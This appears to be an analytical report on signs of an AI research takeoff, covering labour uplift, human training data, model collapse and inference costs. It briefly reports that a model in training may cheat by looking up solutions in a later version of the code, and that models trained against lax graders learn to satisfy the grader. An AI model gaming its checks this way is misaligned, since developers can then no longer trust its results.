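If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of progress, as Redwood Research assumes, they must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace. If they supplied half, they must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, partly because AI may not have caused the whole acceleration.

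To work out how much labour this faster progress would require, she assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, which makes the rate of finding better algorithms proportional to the square root of labour. Algorithms that improve two to three times as fast would then require four to nine times as much labour.

The result depends heavily on both assumptions. In the table, algorithms account for two-thirds of normal progress, and the exponent on labour varies over the range that Redwood considers plausible.

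| Overall speed-up from AI | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour needed, exponent 0.7 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 times | 1.7 times | 2.1 times | 3.5 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.05 times | 2.8 times | 4.2 times | 11 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 3.7 times | 6.3 times | 21 times |
| 3 times | 4 times | 7.2 times | 16 times | 100 times |

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, and growth in the human workforce no longer makes up for this. AI's contribution then has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the uplift needed, initially between four and nine, may have risen to about ten after several months of faster progress.

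The labour uplift calculated in this step depends on how much research effort each improvement takes. If each improvement now takes 26% more effort than it would have on the old trend, total effort must be 2.5 × 1.26 = 3.15 times as high, and squaring that gives a labour uplift of about ten. If each improvement takes twice the effort, the uplift needed is 25.

The economists' September calibration implies an even steeper increase. It assumed that efficiency triples every year and that the effort needed for further progress grows in proportion. After six months at 2.5 times that pace, efficiency would be 2.3 times as high as on the old trend, and the labour uplift needed would be more than 30. Staff report an uplift of 12, so the effort needed may be growing more slowly than the calibration assumed, or something besides AI labour may have helped, such as the extra experiment compute that Tadepalli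 suspects.

Cotra notes that the staff polls agree surprisingly well with her figure of ten. But the poll result also needs adjusting downward. In Redwood's formula, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find, a 12-fold uplift would make overall progress almost three times as fast. Some of the gap between that and observed progress could be delay, since work that staff did in October will mostly improve later models, and some could be exaggeration.

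The tenfold figure measures serial labour acceleration, meaning the effect is as if every researcher did everything ten times faster. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring more people, no matter how many.

### An earlier speed-up that owed little to AI

AI progress had already sped up once, before AI agents could do much research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the length of the tasks that models can complete, and a set of mathematics tests. It did not find strong evidence in the fourth, a coding test called WeirdML.

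A flexible enough curve can fit almost any data, including noise. To guard against this, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well each predicted the later ones, mainly over the next six months. The curves ranged from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

Across the three measures that accelerated, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted scores best. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. Scores jumped once when they arrived, then rose two to three times as fast as before. Several other accelerating curves predicted scores nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact rate. It also could not separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of more reinforcement learning and inference compute, which arrived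 at about the same time.

Anthropic may have had the same speed-up as OpenAI, only later. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) made this case in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun that year, after METR published its assessment. On the ordinary Epoch index, the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's did not speed up. Anthropic's rate of progress then roughly doubled in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had. Each company has therefore had one doubling. If AI's help with research were the cause, nostalgebraist would expect the leading edge of the field to have doubled its pace twice and to be moving four times as fast as before.

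This explanation fits Anthropic's slow stretch before late 2025 and METR's view that factors other than AI mattered at first. It also means that a lasting change in the trend is not by itself evidence that AI caused it, because OpenAI's pace stayed high after 2024 without much help from AI. METR's case for AI's present role depends on evidence that outsiders can't see.

Future models could help decide between the two explanations. If Anthropic was catching up in reinforcement learning, its pace should stay about the same. If AI is now driving progress, the pace should rise further as the models improve, and companies with similar agents should speed up as well. OpenAI has not had a second acceleration, even though its agents already work more hours than its researchers, which is some evidence against AI as the cause. But most of the growth in agents' hours came after June 2026, too late to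 have much effect on the models nostalgebraist could compare.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate the gains. The three measures in Epoch AI's study that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and companies have trained their models heavily. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration; it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on that kind of task. However, there was only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

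Progress of this kind may not carry over to work that is harder to grade, such as choosing long-term research directions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### Why twice as fast is not yet a takeoff

If a company's yearly gain rises from 15 points to 29 and stays there, its progress has sped up once but is no longer accelerating. In a takeoff, the yearly gain would keep rising, perhaps from 29 points to 40 and then 60, even if the company stopped adding staff and chips. METR's main estimate uses a straight line for the whole year after October 2025, so it can't show whether the pace was still rising. Anthropic also kept hiring and buying chips throughout, which could also have raised the pace.

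The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues put the strength of the feedback loop at about 0.6, when self-sustaining acceleration needs more than 1. METR's result might seem to refute this, but a loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. Suppose its strength is 0.5. Every gain that comes from outside inputs, such as more chips, then leads through AI's help to a further gain half as large, which leads to another a quarter as large, and so on:

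1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2

At a loop strength of 0.5, progress is eventually twice as fast as it would be without AI, but it still depends on outside inputs and would slow down if they stopped growing. At a strength of 0.6, progress would eventually be 2.5 times as fast. The threshold is 1 because the series has no finite sum at that strength or above.

A doubled pace is therefore about what the September estimate would predict, but it doesn't confirm the estimate. Later rounds of gains take time to arrive, so a loop that doubles the pace within a year may be stronger than 0.5. A loop that had already passed the threshold would also double the pace before increasing it further.

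Cotra's estimate offers another check. With the calibration's central figures, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15% to meet the threshold. If Anthropic's models gained about 29 points in a year and labour uplift rose tenfold, the uplift grew by about 8% per point. That is about half the required increase and close to the 9% implied by the earlier staff estimates. The same cautions apply to this figure.

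*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) examines each link in the loop in light of METR's findings. Tom Davidson of Forethought now thinks that gains in capability produce much more research labour than he had believed, because labour seems to have grown so much during only two years' worth of progress. He changed his view less on how far labour can make up for scarce compute. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the most extreme compute bottlenecks. But compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and some algorithms may work only at scales that need ever larger training runs.

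The last link in the loop is the effect of research effort on AI capability. Davidson argues that if AI did not cause much of the acceleration, the same research effort must have produced more progress than expected, unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up. Doubting AI's role is therefore partly a reason to think that research effort produces more progress, which would also strengthen the loop. Davidson considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before, but thinks it "could still go either way."

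*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Davidson gives this finding only a little weight, because METR was not confident in it and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks.

### How far forecasts moved

Others reacted more strongly. Cotra calls the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, and writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. That would put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had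 put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", able to replace a company's human researchers, in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Some assumed no further acceleration, so the forecast doesn't depend entirely on a takeoff having begun.

Their main model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. The median moved later when they also required a factor of only 1.2 in May. They could not establish why their earlier forecasts had been wrong, and published quickly because they considered the matter urgent.

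Mowshowitz was not surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, but he had not expected so many other people to be. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

How surprising the result is depends on where the true speedup falls in METR's range. The figure of 1.7 assumes that the overall pace doubled, which is the central estimate, and that AI caused 80% of the increase, which is a guess. If the overall pace is instead 1.3 times the old one and AI's share is still 80%, AI has made progress only about 1.2 times as fast, which is within the range Greenblatt expected.

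## Whether frontier models still need human-generated data

Anthropic's faster progress came from models trained on an enormous amount of human work. If every improvement needs more of that work, the need for it could limit the pace of progress even after AI has taken over the research. The second proposed indicator is therefore whether frontier models, the most capable ones, still depend on data that people produce. There are at least five kinds of such data.

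| Kind of human data | Example | When its value runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Articles, forum posts and published code | It rarely does, because each new model can learn from it again |
| Demonstrations | A banker builds a financial model step by step | When the model does the work as well as the demonstrator |
| Ratings | A person picks the better of two answers | When people can't tell which answer is better |
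| Tasks and grading criteria | A faulty program, with tests that a repair must pass | When the model nearly always succeeds |
| Records of use | A programmer's corrections to a coding agent | When the model stops making those mistakes |

A company can own a large *stock* of such data and still need a continuing *flow* of it. OpenAI has bought hundreds of copies of websites for its agents to practise on, at about $20,000 each, according to SemiAnalysis. These are part of its stock, since it pays once and reuses them for later models. Individual tasks stay useful for less time. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, report that a developer might discard a task once the model succeeds at about 70% of its attempts. The developer then needs harder tasks.

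Every frontier model depends on existing human-generated data, since models learn language from text that people wrote. This dependence doesn't limit a takeoff, because training on the data doesn't use it up. The important question is whether, and by how much, progress would slow if people stopped producing new data.

Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, says that a shortage of good internet text was holding back pretraining in 2025, but overall progress kept up because companies had turned to reinforcement learning. The switch reduced their need for new web text but increased their need for tasks and grading criteria.

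### Learning without new human examples

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess without studying human games. It played against itself, beginning with random moves. The rules determined who won each game, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely. Its opponent improved whenever it did, so the games never became too easy. It mastered chess in four hours of training.

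Self-play needs a world that a computer can simulate exactly and a rule that settles every result. Transformer contrasts AlphaZero with self-driving cars, which have taken decades to develop because safety and practical limits slow each round of practice. AI research resembles both. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 debate on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt points out that an agent can practise training small models on a few chips and see at once whether it has succeeded. He thinks decisions about the largest experiments are the hardest to practise, because a company can run only a few such experiments.

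Language models can also learn by trial and error when a program can check their answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which learned to reason by practicing on problems with known answers, without human-written solutions to imitate. During this training, its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. But it had already learned from a huge amount of human text in pretraining.

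This method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. The model typically attempts each task many times, and training reinforces whatever the successful attempts did differently. If all the attempts fail, there is nothing to reinforce. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 64 attempts about 73% of the time:

1 − 0.98^64 ≈ 0.73

A model with a one-in-10,000 chance of solving a task on each attempt has only about a 0.6% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

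Human demonstrations can raise a model's chance of success enough for this training to begin. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel therefore argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that companies need vast numbers of expert demonstrations in every field they want a model to master. But a developer can sometimes use easier tasks instead. Barber and Denain describe training sets that mix tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. As the model learns from the easier tasks, it begins to succeed at some tasks it had always failed.

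AI can also produce the tasks. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so a model can write many mathematics problems and a program can discard those whose answers fail the check. Greenblatt suggests a version for AI research, in which someone plants a subtle bug in the code for training a model and rewards an agent for finding it. Whoever planted the bug already knows the right answer. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 research project, a model set itself programming puzzles, a computer ran the code to check its solutions, and the model trained on the results. People supplied none of the puzzles, although this model too had been pretrained on human text.

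In *distillation*, a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of the stronger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Companies that are catching up need less human data if they use distillation, but somebody must first build the stronger model.

The leading companies can use a variation in which a model generates training data for its successor. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task in a set on any one attempt. If it makes ten independent attempts at each task, and a reliable program identifies the correct solutions, the company will have solutions to about 89% of the tasks. The next model can train on these solutions and learn to produce them on the first attempt. Davidson expects AI to produce better examples than any human ones this way, by using a lot of time and compute on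 each.

Models that train without human examples still depend on human standards, however. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test. A solution can pass every test and still be badly designed. A model trained against such a grader learns to satisfy the grader, so people still have to improve the grading criteria. This is less of a problem when the goal can be measured directly, such as training a model to the same accuracy with less compute.

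### Model collapse

Training on AI output can cause *model collapse*. If each model learns only from the previous model's output, small errors build up and rare material disappears.

The same thing happens with a bell curve. Suppose someone draws 60 numbers from a bell curve, fits a new bell curve to them, draws 60 numbers from the new curve, and so on. The *variance* of the numbers measures how widely they spread around their average. In a sample of 60, it is on average only 59/60 of the variance of the curve they came from, because a sample's own average always lies slightly closer to its numbers than the true centre does. Each round therefore multiplies the expected variance by 59/60. After 40 rounds it is:

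(59/60)^40 ≈ 0.51

About half of the variance is gone, although each round removed no more than 2% on average. The loss is greatest among extreme values, because a sample of 60 contains few of them and the next curve makes them even rarer. In a language model, the extremes would be unusual facts, styles and ideas.

Correcting for the bias of 59/60 in each round would keep the average variance steady over many repetitions of the whole process, but only because the variance would grow a lot in a few of them. In a typical repetition, it would still fall by about half.

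Keeping some real data in each round prevents the variance from collapsing. If six of the 60 numbers in each round come from the original curve and the other 54 from the latest copy, the expected variance settles at about 92% of its original value. If half of the numbers are real, it settles at about 98%. The real numbers can come from a large, fixed archive, so preventing this kind of collapse doesn't require new human data.

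Checking a model's output also helps, because the checker adds information that the model lacks. A program that discards wrong answers keeps those errors out of the next model's training data. But it doesn't preserve variety, because a model that solves every problem the same way can pass every check.

Developers mix human and synthetic data. Davidson notes that with current methods, purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that includes human data. AI can also make a fixed amount of human text more useful for training by rewriting it. The Chinese company Moonshot tested this for its model Kimi K2 in 2025. A model trained ten times on the same encyclopaedia text answered about 24% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with about 29% for a model trained once on each of ten reworded versions.

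### What AI companies are buying

The flow of human data is growing fast. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor, which hires contractors to train AI, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build general-purpose models. Mercor may have taken some of this business from competitors, but other data companies have also grown large. Surge AI, which is older, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

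Much of the money goes to *environments*, the simulated workplaces in which agents practise. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program in which an agent has to make a table of revenue by region, which a grader then compares with a correct one. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year.

Specialised start-ups build many of these environments, and so do older data companies, which can quickly find people for a large project. Software companies sometimes help build environments around their own products. AI companies also do more of the work themselves, partly to keep their plans secret and partly because they already employ the experts in AI research.

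Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, while a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. The start-up Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute to train a model on each task, so a faulty task can waste more money on compute than the developer saved by buying a cheap one.

People in the industry disagree about how scarce experts are. Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs finds them scarce. For environments that teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions, he says, the world has "only so many top red teamers", the specialists who devise such attacks. One of the founders Barber and Denain interviewed said finding experts wasn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work was. Contractors may secretly use a language model to do their work, and a model in training may find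 a way to cheat, for example by looking up the solution in a later version of the code.

Both views can be right, because there are many more accountants than people who can attack a frontier model. Experts in frontier AI research are also rare, but they already work at the companies that need their data.

### Whether progress would slow without new data

Greenblatt thinks new human data matters much less than the spending suggests. In his view, environments have improved since 2024 mainly because companies have learned which ones to build and now use a lot of AI labour to build them. He estimates that if each company could spend only about $100 million a year on experts who make or label individual pieces of data, AI progress would be less than 25% slower. He also notes that Anthropic doesn't seem to hire many mathematicians or cybersecurity experts for this work, but its models keep getting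 better at mathematics and cybersecurity.

Patel disagreed, citing a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize. Greenblatt replied that companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel said that data's smaller share of spending doesn't show it is unimportant, since oil makes up only about 1.5% of the economy but the economy would stop without it.

At Greenblatt's ratios, data accounts for about 5–9% of what companies spend on data and compute together. If they divide that money sensibly, a small cut in data would reduce the benefit they get from the two in proportion to that share, so a 1% cut would reduce it by about 0.05–0.09%.

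The effect of a large cut depends on how well other inputs can replace human data. If the elasticity stayed at 0.07 however little human data a company bought, cutting the data by 90% would reduce the benefit by only about 15%, because 0.1^0.07 is about 0.85. If nothing could replace the data, the same cut could reduce the benefit by 90%. Patel's comparison with oil assumes that human data has no good substitute, while Greenblatt's estimate assumes that AI-made tasks are a good substitute.

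The evidence favours Greenblatt for skills that a program can check, where AI already makes usable tasks, but it is weaker for other skills. Patel lists job advertisements for experts to write realistic legal documents and polish Word files, and companies would be unlikely to pay for such specific work if skills carried over easily between fields. But these examples concern office jobs, not the AI research that a takeoff depends on.

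Greenblatt suggests an almost direct test of the indicator, which would compare two versions of a model. One version's later training would use the best current methods, internet data and a tiny amount of expert help. The other's would use 2024 methods and a great deal of expert help. He expects the first to do quite well. But the AI that sets up the training might only pass on its own abilities, so a company would need to check that the new model could surpass the one that taught it.

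### Davidson and Reed on the skills of research

Davidson thinks AI could eventually remove most of the need for human data by inventing a way to learn from far fewer examples. People already learn this way, so it is possible. Patel calculates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words or word fragments by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens or hundreds of trillions, which can be close to a million times as many.

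Bigger models alone would not close this gap. In 2022, DeepMind researchers fitted the following formula to the prediction error of language models:

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that no model can avoid. When a developer splits compute optimally between N and D, the term with N is about 0.82 times as large as the term with D. An infinitely large model would remove the term with N, so the term with D could grow 1.82-fold without raising the total error. The developer could then use about 8.5 times less data, because 1.82^(1/0.28) is about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must learn in a fundamentally different way from models.

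Davidson expects automated researchers to find such a way. He argues that a learning method usually works outside the field it was developed in, even though a trained network often doesn't. For example, a network trained only on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method could train a network to play either game. Automated researchers could develop a method on coding and mathematics, then test it on unfamiliar software, such as specialised accounting programs.

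Reed objects that more efficient learning doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist. Reed also argues that without a varied set of real problems, AI researchers in a data centre couldn't tell which learning method was best. Davidson replies to the second objection that digital tasks are varied enough that success across them would be good evidence of success elsewhere.

The disagreement is smaller when it comes to AI research itself. Davidson concedes that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of research in the first place. Code is plentiful, but there are few records of people exercising good research taste. If skills learned through reinforcement learning don't transfer well to new tasks, companies may have to build training environments for most of a researcher's work or record what researchers do on their screens.

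Davidson calculates that 1,000 people who record their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience, and a large AI company could do this with its own staff. McIntyre warns that such recordings are probably too unstructured for current methods. They also wouldn't follow any project for more than four months, so models would learn little from them about choosing long-term research directions. This supports Reed's claim that some research skills take time to record, though only for the skills with the slowest feedback.

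Davidson and Reed disagree more about what happens after AI has matched human researchers. Davidson expects a "paradigm tax". AI now learns standard methods from millions of human-written articles, discussions and programs, but none will exist for a method that AI has just invented. A few AI-written papers won't be enough, because models learn poorly from a handful of examples. AI would have to write a large and varied collection of its own or learn more efficiently. Davidson would be surprised if all the data problems together more than doubled the length of a software-driven explosion. Reed thinks AI will be particularly bad at inventing new approaches, and that many small delays could add several years to a takeoff.

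Agents' work inside AI companies already gives some idea of how large this handicap might be. These companies keep many of their methods secret, so models can learn little about them from the internet, yet Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. Greenblatt estimates that in about an hour, a current model can learn an unfamiliar codebase as well as a person might in a few weeks, but not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. He estimates that models from early 2025 could match only what a person learns in about a day. If this trend continues, AI will need fewer written examples of each new method. The evidence is limited, however, because most private code still uses familiar ideas, and a new kind of neural network might not.

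### Better data as algorithmic progress

Better training data lets a developer reach a given capability with less compute, so it counts towards algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would have improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The designs of the two models don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

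In an experiment published by the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and the student Jerry Han tested how much of the gain comes from data. They took one published method for building models and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models with different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer methods cut it by a factor of 3.7.

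The public collections improved mainly because researchers got better at selecting text. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that enough Reddit users had liked. For later collections, researchers searched the whole web and trained programs to recognise text that improves a model.

The result may not hold for frontier models. The largest training runs in the experiment used about 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3 did in 2020. Small models can store little, so careful data selection matters more for them. The experiment also couldn't measure what Patel and Han consider the main benefit of new designs, which is that they make very large training runs possible.

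The benefits of some designs also grow with scale. Epoch AI describes a comparison in which the network design behind today's language models was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at a small amount of compute, and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that amount. A company that only enlarges its training runs can therefore appear to be inventing better algorithms.

Even if most progress comes from better data, it may not require more data from people. Greenblatt distinguishes between paying experts to write examples and researching which existing text to use. The research produced most of the gains that Patel and Han measured, and it requires chips and experiments but hardly any new human writing. AI is well suited to this research because an agent can train small models on different selections of text and compare the results.

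The gains from selecting text will eventually run out, however, because the web contains only so much good text. Patel and Han's results suggest roughly how much this could slow the feedback loop. In their experiment, newer data and methods together improved efficiency about 1.57-fold a year, while newer methods alone improved it 1.24-fold a year, which is about half the rate on a logarithmic scale.

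If the same were true at the frontier and data stopped improving, the return to research in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration would fall from about 1 to 0.5. To sustain an acceleration, each extra point on the Epoch index would then have to raise research productivity by more than 30%, instead of 15%. This case is pessimistic because AI can also make new data, and the experiment didn't test synthetic data or reinforcement learning.

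Davidson expects a milder version of the same problem once AI has to make data better than the best human work. But data in some fields is already close to the best human work. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to demonstrate their work. Davidson reasons that if progress in such fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

### A takeoff that still uses human data

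A takeoff could happen while people still supply data, provided that each round of progress needs less of their time than the last. Suppose a company's experts can supply 10,000 hours a month, and successive generations of models would take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months to develop if expert time were not a constraint. The table shows how much expert time each generation can use without delaying development.

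| Time to develop the generation | Expert hours available | Time it would take if every generation needed 120,000 expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 120,000 | 12 months |
| 6 months | 60,000 | 12 months |
| 4 months | 40,000 | 12 months |
| 3 months | 30,000 | 12 months |

If every generation needed 120,000 hours, none could take less than a year. For generations to keep arriving faster, the expert hours each one needs must fall at least as fast as its development time. The company could use the same amount of expert time every year throughout the takeoff, spread over more and more generations. Collecting data in advance would postpone the limit but not remove it.

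Whether the hours per generation can fall this fast depends on two opposing trends. AI is doing more of the work of writing tasks and grading answers, so an expert can produce more data in an hour. But as models improve, the remaining tasks get harder, and fewer people are good enough to write or grade them. Eventually nobody will be good enough, and models will learn little from human demonstrations. Progress will then depend on AI-made data and the results of experiments.

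In AI research, the need for human data overlaps with the need for human labour, because a researcher who corrects an agent is also producing training data. If agents still need thousands of such corrections to learn good judgement, people are still doing an essential part of the thinking, and this should also show up in AI's share of AI research. The two indicators are therefore not independent evidence, and both could change at about the same time.

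A company's spending on data is a poor guide to its dependence on people, so the most useful figures would be the number of expert hours that go into each generation of models and the share of training tasks that AI creates without human help. If Greenblatt's estimate is right and applies to Anthropic, the company would still improve its models at least 1.5 times as fast as it did before late 2025, even under strict limits on buying expert data.

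## Inference cost against capability gains

The third proposed indicator is the cost of inference compared with what models can do. It matters because, if AI could do the research and needed little human help to learn, the amount of research it did would depend on how many copies a company's chips could run. People in the industry say that AI is getting cheaper at a record pace and that their AI bills keep rising. Both statements are true because they refer to different costs.

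### Three costs that can move in different directions

Suppose the best model of one year can fix a software bug for $5, while a person would need an hour and charge $100. A year later, a small new model can make the same fix for 50 cents. For $50, the new best model can do a job that would take a person ten hours and cost $1,000.

| Cost | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fixed-capability cost*: the cheapest way to fix the one-hour bug | $5 | $0.50 | Ten times lower |
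| *Frontier cost*: the longest job the best model can do | $5 | $50 | Ten times higher |
| *Relative cost*: the best model's cost as a share of a person's | 5% | 5% | None |

Relative cost is closest to what a takeoff depends on, but a company with a fixed stock of chips has to measure it in chips instead of dollars. If prices in the example track chip use, a chip running the best model does as many human hours of work in the second year as in the first, but on longer jobs. A chip running the small model does ten times as much of the easier work.

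Companies may use AI for research even when it costs more than a human researcher. A company that can't find more top researchers might pay several times a researcher's salary for AI that does the same work, especially if the AI works faster.

### From chips to researchers

The simplest way to estimate the size of an AI workforce is to divide the compute available for inference by the compute that one AI worker needs. The forum post *Counting AGIs* applies this method to future AI that could do people's jobs. If each copy needs a lot of compute, the first such AI might change almost nothing, but if each needs little, there could be hundreds of millions of copies.

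In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that the company could deploy about 7 million. This is a tiny fraction of the world's workforce but far more than any AI company's research staff. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported an upper limit of nearly 2 billion agents worldwide, assuming they run on cheap models. Such models may not be good enough for research, so a count of digital workers has to allow for their quality.

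Cunningham and colleagues do this with a simple formula:

effective AI researchers = inference compute × capability^γ

The exponent γ (gamma) measures how much quality counts relative to quantity. A 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson comparing the benefits of training and inference compute implies a value between 0.15 and 0.3. Capability is again the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so each extra point multiplies the number of effective researchers by e^γ, which is 1.16 at the low value and 1.35 at the high one. Fifteen extra points, roughly what a tenfold rise in training compute brings, are worth 9 times as many copies at the low value and 90 times as many at the high one.

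A company with a fixed number of chips therefore gains from a better model as long as the compute per copy rises by less than these factors. If a model with 15 extra points needs five times as much compute per copy, the company can run only a fifth as many copies. Its number of effective researchers still almost doubles at the low value of γ and increases 18-fold at the high one.

### The share of spending that a takeoff would need

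The formula also helps with the number for which Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence, the effect of capability on research effort. A one percent rise in capability adds γ percent to the number of effective AI researchers. The benefit to research as a whole depends on how important AI labour is, which the economists measure by its share of research spending. If a company divides its budget sensibly and spends 20% of it on running AI researchers, one percent more AI labour adds about 0.2% to its research effort. So:

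effect of capability on research effort = γ × inference's share of research spending

In their test for self-sustaining acceleration, this effect times the return to research (about 1) times the effect of efficiency on capability (about 6.5) must exceed 1. Rearranging gives the share that inference would need:

inference's share of research spending > 1 / (6.5 × γ)

For this loop to sustain an acceleration, a company would have to spend about 51% of its budget on inference if γ is 0.3 and about 103% if γ is 0.15. No company can spend more than its whole budget, so the loop could not sustain an acceleration at the lower value. These percentages are calculated from the economists' figures, but the economists do not report them. The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates of the return to research given earlier.

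| Return to research | Share needed if γ is 0.15 | If γ is 0.2 | If γ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 123% | 92% | 61% |
| 1.0 | 103% | 77% | 51% |
| 1.1 | 90% | 67% | 45% |
| 2.1 | 49% | 37% | 24% |

The calculation assumes that companies already spend the right amount on each input, that better models help research only by adding to AI labour, and that better algorithms raise capability as much as more training compute does. The estimate of γ is also weak, because it predates reasoning models and because Cunningham and colleagues obtained it by dividing results from two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

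### OpenAI's hundredfold increase

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of their research spending goes to inference. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a family of models, gives the nearest public figure: the share of research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold over the previous six months.

A share that grows 100-fold must have started at 1% or less. It could have ended up anywhere from a fraction of a percent to nearly all of OpenAI's research compute, and the larger it is, the less room it has to grow. The figure also covers only compute, while the threshold above covers all research spending, including salaries.

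Over the same six months, agents across the company increased their use of tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, only about 22-fold. Researchers may have increased their use faster than other staff, or each token may have needed more compute because people had moved to larger models. OpenAI cautions that neither figure measures research progress.

The inference share was probably still small last summer. The daily figures given earlier imply that OpenAI's researchers each used an average of at least $940 of AI a day. Suppose a company has a research budget of $20 billion, which is half of what Anthropic now spends on compute for all purposes, going by Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the company's 2,000 researchers each use $1,000 of AI on 250 days a year, the total is $500 million, or 2.5% of the budget.

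Getting from 2.5% to 51% would take a 20-fold increase. Emberson estimates that AI use by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month, and at that pace, that would take less than five months. But long before then, the company would have to take the money from salaries or from chips for experiments.

A spending share of 2.5% also implies a very weak feedback loop. Even with γ at 0.3, each extra ECI point would raise research effort by only 0.75%, while estimates by Anthropic staff implied about 9%. The staff estimates are probably too high, but the spending share is probably misleading too. Companies that double their AI use every month evidently still use less than would suit them, so the share understates how much AI labour is worth to them and will be a better guide once it stops changing so quickly.

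The share OpenAI spends on AI labour rose steeply as it became cheaper, which suggests that AI labour can replace some other research inputs. If AI labour were as strong a complement to the rest of research as bolts are to the rest of a car, that share would have fallen. When bolts get cheaper, a car maker doesn't put more of them in each car, so they become a smaller part of its costs. Part of the rise in OpenAI's share, though, probably came from agents becoming good enough to use at all.

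### Thirteen times cheaper each year

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill over three years.

In January 2025, OpenAI's model o3 could score 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the GPT-5.6 models, did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics, compared with 7- to 10-fold in games.

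The price of a given score falls fastest when a model first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is down to 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra for it until competitors catch up.

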